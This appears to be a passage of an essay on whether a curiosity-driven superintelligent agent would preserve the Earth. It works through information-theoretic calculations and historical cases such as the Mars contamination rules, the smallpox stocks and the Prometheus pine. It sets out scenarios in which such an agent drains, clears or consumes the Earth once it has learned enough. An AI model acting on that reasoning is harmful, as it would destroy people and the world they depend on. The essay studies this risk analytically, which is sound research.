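A source has a flow in the agent's calculation only if it holds information that the agent could get nowhere else, since observations that the agent could predict from other sources would be worth nothing. But holding such information isn't enough to ensure that the agent preserves the source. Suppose the last lake of its kind yields 0.005 nats per step about organisms that live only there, while instruments in its basin would yield 0.01 nats per step about ordinary weather. If both flows were constant, the agent would drain the lake, because it values a nat about a unique organism no more than a nat about rain.

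The reply is stronger if the agent can study the rival source later. The agent can study both the lake and the weather only if it starts with the lake, because the lake will be gone once it has studied the weather. If there is only a limited amount to learn about the weather, the agent loses little by learning it later, as with the rival that ran out. A patient agent would then study the lake first and for a long time. But if the weather instruments would yield new information forever, the agent would permanently lose one step of their observations for every step it spent on the lake.

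Uniqueness therefore tends to get a source studied first, but it doesn't protect the source permanently. Once the lake's flow of new information has fallen far enough, the agent drains it, even though no other lake like it exists.

### A small share of the sunlight

The last reply is that the Earth is too small to be worth taking, which is partly why Schmidhuber expected machines to leave for space. Yudkowsky answers this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. He compares leaving the Earth that light to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, giving away $77, which is the same share of his wealth. Yudkowsky argues that being rich doesn't lead Arnault to hand over $77 for something he doesn't want, and that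 a superintelligence likewise wouldn't spare the Earth its sunlight just because it had plenty.

That argument concerns a superintelligence with no interest in the Earth. A knowledge-seeking agent would have some interest, so a second part of the comparison fits it better. Even if Arnault valued a biscuit at more than $77, he wouldn't pay $77 for it if he could get the same biscuit for less elsewhere. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues, nothing guarantees that the Earth can produce more from its sunlight than a superintelligence could.

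If information grows in proportion to resources, the size of the solar system has no effect on this comparison. Suppose the agent would learn a billion nats per step by using all the sunlight. The Earth's share of that light would yield about 0.45 nats, so, leaving D aside, the agent would spare the Earth only while it expected to learn more than that from it. If the Sun were ten times as bright and the agent still learned as much per watt, the Earth would receive ten times as much light, and that light would yield ten times as much information. If there were instead ten suns of the original brightness, the Earth's share of the total would be a tenth as large but would still yield 0.45 nats.

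The small share does set a low standard for the Earth, which needs to supply only one nat in every 2.2 billion that the agent learns. Because the Earth is the only place known to have life, it might well meet that standard for a long time, though not necessarily after the agent had learned most of what it could from studying life.

Having plenty of resources would lower r if each addition taught the agent less than the one before. If doubling the agent's sunlight raised its learning by only 1%, the Earth's share would be worth about 0.0065 nats per step instead of 0.45. Such diminishing returns are plausible. For example, after many flips of a coin, doubling the number of flips adds only about 0.35 nats to what the agent knows about the coin's bias. Computing power doesn't inherently have diminishing returns. The forum essay *on eating the sun* cites a physical bound on calculations per second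 that rises in proportion to a computer's energy, most of which is in its mass. But an ideal agent would gain no information from doing more calculations.

The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, but a new agent that had not yet left the Earth would have only the Earth's resources. Each forest or city would be a large share of those resources, and the agent might clear many of them before sunlight became easy to collect in large amounts.

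The agent would also have no reason to treat preserving the Earth as an all-or-nothing choice. Yudkowsky estimates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, which is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the planet. An agent interested mainly in people could feed them all and put most of the planet's surface to other uses. Whether it did so would depend on what it still expected to learn from the forests and oceans, and from people who lived among them.

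## What scientists have done with irreplaceable objects of study

People are curious too, and they have often had to choose between keeping a thing and destroying it to learn more. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* cites the sterilization of Mars probes and the protection of the Nicobar islanders from contact as evidence that curiosity leads to preservation.

The islanders are weak evidence because people protect them largely for the islanders' own sake. Other cases are more useful because scientists themselves had to decide and recorded their reasons.

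### Leaving remains in the ground

An archaeologist can dig through a layer of soil only once. European countries began signing a revised convention on archaeological heritage in Valletta, Malta, in January 1992. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (1992) on the convention calls excavation a last resort. It says archaeologists should first survey a site, then use non-destructive techniques and sampling, and dig only if they still need to. The timing rule gives the same order.

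Digging can destroy information that the digger does not notice. All that remains of a wooden building may be a stain in the soil, and an object can lose all its scientific value when someone removes it from its surroundings. Remains also start to decay once exposed. The convention therefore provides for reserves, even where nothing is visible on the surface, to keep evidence "to be studied by later generations" (United Nations, 1997).

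Waiting makes sense if later archaeologists will learn more from the same site. Suppose a dig would yield 10 nats now, or 15 nats in 30 years with better methods. With a yearly discount factor γ of 0.99, the later dig is worth 11.1 nats today, so waiting is better. But if there is also a 3% chance each year that builders will destroy the site, the later dig is worth only 4.4 nats, and digging now is better.

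Under the convention, if a building project has to go ahead, archaeologists should excavate first and the developer should pay. Sometimes they can cover the remains again and let the builders work on top, which leaves something for future researchers. Archaeologists generally prefer to wait because they take a long view, but they make exceptions when a particular site is in danger.

### Moon samples sealed for half a century

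In December 1972 the Apollo 17 astronauts Eugene Cernan and Harrison Schmitt hammered a tube into the Moon's surface and brought back a column of soil in two halves. The upper half travelled in an ordinary container, which scientists opened in 2019. The lower half stayed sealed until 23 March 2022, when NASA staff opened it in Houston. Lori Glaze, who directed planetary science at the agency, said NASA had expected future scientists to have new techniques and questions.

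At γ = 0.99 per year, the 49-year delay was worthwhile if scientists could learn at least 1.64 times as much from the sample in 2022 as in 1972. At γ = 0.95, they would have had to learn more than 12 times as much. Even that isn't absurd, since scientists in 2022 had methods the Apollo teams lacked, such as non-destructive 3-D imaging.

Scientists also lost little by waiting. NASA kept back only some of its samples, so there was plenty of other Moon rock to study in the meantime, and a sealed tube in a laboratory was unlikely to be lost or damaged.

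The Apollo samples fit the preservation argument well, except that many of the people who chose to wait could not expect to study the sealed samples themselves and were saving them for their successors. An agent that values only its own knowledge, and puts its chance of surviving each year at 95%, would give little weight to an observation 49 years away. Scientists can be more patient than their own lifespans would suggest because they care what other people will learn. The archaeological reserves depend on the same concern for later generations.

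### Keeping Mars clean

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes the planetary protection rules that space agencies use to comply with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The rules restrict landers bound for Mars and the icy moons Europa and Enceladus because contamination "could compromise future investigations" (COSPAR, 2024).

A few microbes from Earth could make Martian soil less informative without damaging anything on Mars. Suppose scientists think there is a 10% chance that a patch of soil contains native life, and they have a test that always detects life but can't tell Martian microbes from terrestrial ones. If they know the soil has no microbes from Earth, the test provides an expected 0.325 nats of information about whether native life is present. If there is a 50% chance that an earlier lander left living microbes there, this falls to 0.064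 nats because a positive result could come from either source. Better tests, such as ones that compare genetic sequences, could recover some of the lost information.

COSPAR allows spacecraft to land on Mars, since scientists can learn only so much from a distance, but it limits the risk of contamination. At first its rules limited the probability of contamination to 1 in 10,000. After NASA's two Viking landers reached Mars in 1976 and scientists concluded that the planet was less hospitable than they had thought, COSPAR introduced limits on the number of microbial spores a spacecraft could carry. Scientists were still debating the guidance for Mars in 2025, according to *The COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy For Robotic Missions To Mars* (Cowing, 2025). The latest version of the policy (COSPAR, 2026) adds unified rules for icy worlds.

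Mars is the best evidence for the essay's claim. Space agencies spend extra money and effort to protect it as a source of information, even though nobody lives there whose welfare they need to consider. Studying Mars may show whether life began more than once, and the agencies expect to go on studying it for decades.

Even here, scientists have a motive besides curiosity. A COSPAR presentation on the National Academies website lists a second aim, protecting the Earth from anything harmful that a returning spacecraft might bring back. A knowledge-seeking agent would share that aim only to the extent that it still had something to learn from the Earth or needed the Earth for its own survival.

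### The smallpox virus

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated in 1980. By 1984 only two laboratories still officially held the virus, one in Moscow and one in Atlanta. The Russian collection has since moved to a Siberian research centre called VECTOR.

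*Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2022) describes how close WHO's experts came to destroying both collections. Before a 1986 meeting, a member of the responsible WHO committee consulted about 60 virologists in 21 countries, and only five wanted to keep the virus indefinitely. The committee concluded that cloned pieces of its DNA would be enough for future diagnosis and that research no longer justified growing the virus. In 1990 it set a deadline for destruction, but wanted scientists to sequence the genome first. Russian researchers finished the first sequence in 1992, and the deadline passed the next year.

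| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1990 | WHO's committee calls for destruction by December 1993 |
| 1994 | The committee postpones destruction |
| 1996 | The World Health Assembly moves the date to 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | The Assembly allows the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 and 2007 | The Assembly again allows them to keep it |
| 2011 | The Assembly repeats that they should destroy it, but sets no date |
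| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping it, with a review in 2029 or sooner |

An agent that wanted only knowledge would have decided this easily. Destroying the virus would teach it almost nothing, so the one-time yield D is close to zero. Using the two freezers for something else would teach it little, so the rival yield r is also close to zero. The agent would keep the virus as long as it expected to learn anything from it. It would care about the danger to people only as a threat to other things it wanted to study.

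Scientists disagreed about whether they could still learn anything from the smallpox virus. *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?*, in The Scientist, quotes the doctor Gareth Williams, who called the intact virus "pretty redundant as a research tool" because scientists had sequenced many strains and could make its key proteins in the laboratory. In terms of the preservation argument, he thought the records had replaced the source.

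In *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, Weinstein (2011) argued against destroying the virus because researchers were only beginning to understand how it alters the human immune response. For example, he thought that a mutation that protects some northern Europeans against HIV had probably spread because it also protected their ancestors against smallpox. He admitted that nobody could be certain what role the intact virus would play in future research, but argued that destroying it would rule out any such role.

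A discovery in 2014 gave some support to this caution. Staff at a US government facility in Maryland found 16 old vials, six of which contained live smallpox virus. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that scientists sequenced the six specimens and found three known strains and one unknown strain. Laboratory staff then destroyed all six in front of witnesses. The MICrONS team had likewise recorded the mouse's brain before slicing it, but the smallpox specimens were destroyed for safety, not to learn more.

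Whether scientists have more to learn from the virus also depends on the question. In 2018, most members of WHO's advisory committee thought that researchers didn't need live virus to develop safer vaccines beyond those already under study. They were divided over diagnostic tests, but most thought that researchers still needed the virus to develop antiviral drugs. In November 2024, the committee recommended further work on antivirals and minimal use of live virus for diagnostics, according to WHO.

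All of these are medical uses, so the debate is mostly about information as a means to protecting health. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* likewise gives smallpox preparedness and the response to mpox, a related disease, as the purpose of keeping the virus. Asher notes that a review WHO commissioned in 2010 found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose, but that wouldn't settle the matter for an agent that wanted to understand the virus for its own sake.

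Advances in genetics have made the smallpox virus less irreplaceable. Researchers have built the related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, and could probably do the same for smallpox, although WHO's rules forbid it. This weakens both the case for keeping the stocks, because scientists could recreate the virus, and the case for destroying them, because somebody else could too. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov conclude that destruction would be pointless. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* agrees that the ability to recreate the virus may have made the question moot, but still recommends destruction on ethical and political grounds. If no official stocks existed, any new case would have to result from a deliberate act.

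Politics probably did as much as science to preserve the smallpox virus. Dawn reported that about 20 countries wanted it destroyed immediately in 2011. According to the campaign group Third World Network, the firmest opponents of destruction in 2014 were Russia and the United States, which hold the virus. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov work at VECTOR, one of the two laboratories that would lose their collections. The dispute was over whether scientists had learned all they could from the virus, but no one has shown that the answer determined whether it was kept.

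### The Prometheus pine

On 6 August 1964, Donald Currey, a graduate student in geography, led a team up Wheeler Peak in Nevada to cut down a bristlecone pine. He wanted to reconstruct the region's climate from tree rings, which are wide in wet years and narrow in dry ones. Normally he used a borer to take a thin core from the trunk, which does no permanent damage. According to Rutkow's *American Canopy* (2012), Currey broke one borer on this tree, damaged his spare, and asked the Forest Service for permission to fell it. A ranger consulted his supervisor, decided the tree was like many others, and agreed.

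Currey counted 4,844 rings in the tree he had felled, which local conservationists called Prometheus. It was the oldest known tree in the world. The previous oldest, California's Methuselah, had 4,676 rings.

The National Park Service's *The Prometheus Story* gives the count as 4,862 and lists several conflicting accounts of why Currey needed to cut the tree down. His borer may have broken or been too short, he may not have known how to core such a large tree, or he may have wanted a full cross-section. Rutkow's figures make it plausible that the borer was too short. The trunk was 252 inches around, so if it was circular, its centre was about 40 inches from the surface, and the borer was only 28 inches long.

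Ignorance clearly contributed to the felling. Currey knew the tree was very old, but neither he nor the Forest Service knew it was older than Methuselah, and the ranger thought there were plenty of substitutes. Yet a knowledge-seeking agent with the right information might not have spared the tree either. For a study of past climate, felling it revealed thousands of rings at once, while leaving it alive would have added only one ring a year, and neighbouring trees were recording the same weather.

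If a longer borer could have reached the same rings a year later, though, waiting would have reduced their value to the agent by only 1% at γ = 0.99. The agent would have waited if it expected to learn more than that from the living tree, perhaps about how a pine survives for 5,000 years. Prometheus was a much better source than a younger tree on that question, which Currey was not studying.

Currey later campaigned to protect the area, which became part of Great Basin National Park in 1986. All bristlecone pines now have federal protection. Rutkow adds that felling trees for this kind of research was not unusual in 1964. Edmund Schulman, who had dated Methuselah, admitted to cutting down three others. Few people remember those trees because none turned out to hold a record.

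### Sources that recover and sources that don't

The great auk, a large flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, had no such replacements. Hunters had already killed most of the birds for meat, oil and feathers when museums and private collectors began to compete for the rest. In June 1844, fishermen killed the last known breeding pair on Eldey, an island off Iceland, for a merchant who wanted specimens. About 80 skins survive, but nobody can observe the birds' behavior anymore.

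What each buyer gained from a single purchase decided the great auk's fate, and only part of that gain was information. An eightieth skin taught a naturalist little that the first 79 had not, but collectors wanted skins of their own, and the price rose as the birds became rarer. Competition made this worse, because a buyer who held back would have left the last birds to a rival. Knowledge-seekers that shared what they learned would have needed far fewer skins.

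The ecologists Daniel Simberloff and Edward O. Wilson destroyed their objects of study much more thoroughly but lost far less. In the late 1960s they had six small mangrove islands in Florida Bay fumigated with methyl bromide to kill the insects, spiders and other arthropods. They wanted to test a theory, developed by Wilson and Robert MacArthur, that the number of species on an island settles where new arrivals balance local extinctions. On an undisturbed island they could have observed at most a stable number, but emptying the islands let them see whether the number would return to its earlier level. Within about 250 days, all the islands except the most distant one had regained roughly their original number of species.

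Recovery changes the cost of destruction. If a source yields a constant flow g and recovers fully after T steps, an agent that destroys it loses only

g(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

and not the g/(1 − γ) that a permanent loss would cost. With steps of a month, γ at 0.99 and a recovery time of eight months, the loss is 7.7g, compared with 100g if the source never recovered. Simberloff and Wilson lost even less than such a calculation suggests, because they learned from the recovery itself. They chose destruction for its one-time yield, and could afford it because other islands nearby still had animals that could recolonize the empty ones.

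A larger experiment could break this condition. If an agent fumigated every island in the region at once, no nearby population would remain to recolonize them, and T might become infinite.

### Curiosity among other motives

These cases show that people who want knowledge sometimes preserve its sources and sometimes destroy them, broadly for the reasons the theory predicts. They don't show how often curiosity alone would lead to preservation, because ethics, the law, employers and rivals also influence what scientists do. Archaeologists need permits to excavate, and under the Valletta convention only qualified people with special authorization may use destructive techniques. The Council of Europe applies these rules to state archaeologists as well as private ones, so it doesn't rely on even professionals' curiosity to make them careful.

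The cases are also a poor sample. Sealed Moon rocks are catalogued and famous trees have defenders, but nobody keeps a complete list of the ordinary specimens researchers have used up. Anyone who counted only the well-known cases could reach almost any conclusion by choosing which ones to include.

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* makes a stronger claim, that people preserve more as their technology improves. Archaeology fits this claim. Between the 1969 convention and its 1992 revision, the field shifted from concentrating on excavation towards using geophysical surveys, satellite pictures and laboratory analysis. Better instruments let archaeologists learn more without digging, so they had less to gain from it. But an agent with much better instruments might also finish learning from the intact site sooner, and then have no further reason to keep it. Growing wealth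 and changing ethics could also explain much of the trend.

The essay recommends testing AI models for signs that they prefer complexity. Asking a language model would not be enough, because it could repeat the many pro-conservation views in its training data whatever it would do in practice. A more direct test would give an artificial agent the power to destroy what it was learning from. Aslanides compared knowledge-seeking agents in mazes, but tested whether they would lose interest in a source or get stuck watching noise, not whether they would destroy a source to learn something from it.

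Suppose that, in such a test, an agent can flip a coin of unknown bias as often as it likes, or melt it at any time to learn an unrelated fact worth 0.5 nats. At γ = 0.99, the theory predicts that an information-seeking agent will flip the coin about 100 times and then melt it. An entropy-seeking agent will keep flipping a roughly fair coin forever, because each flip remains unpredictable. If a machine with a curiosity bonus melted the coin on the first step, its designers would know that it planned less far ahead than either ideal agent, or that its bonus poorly measured what it could still learn.
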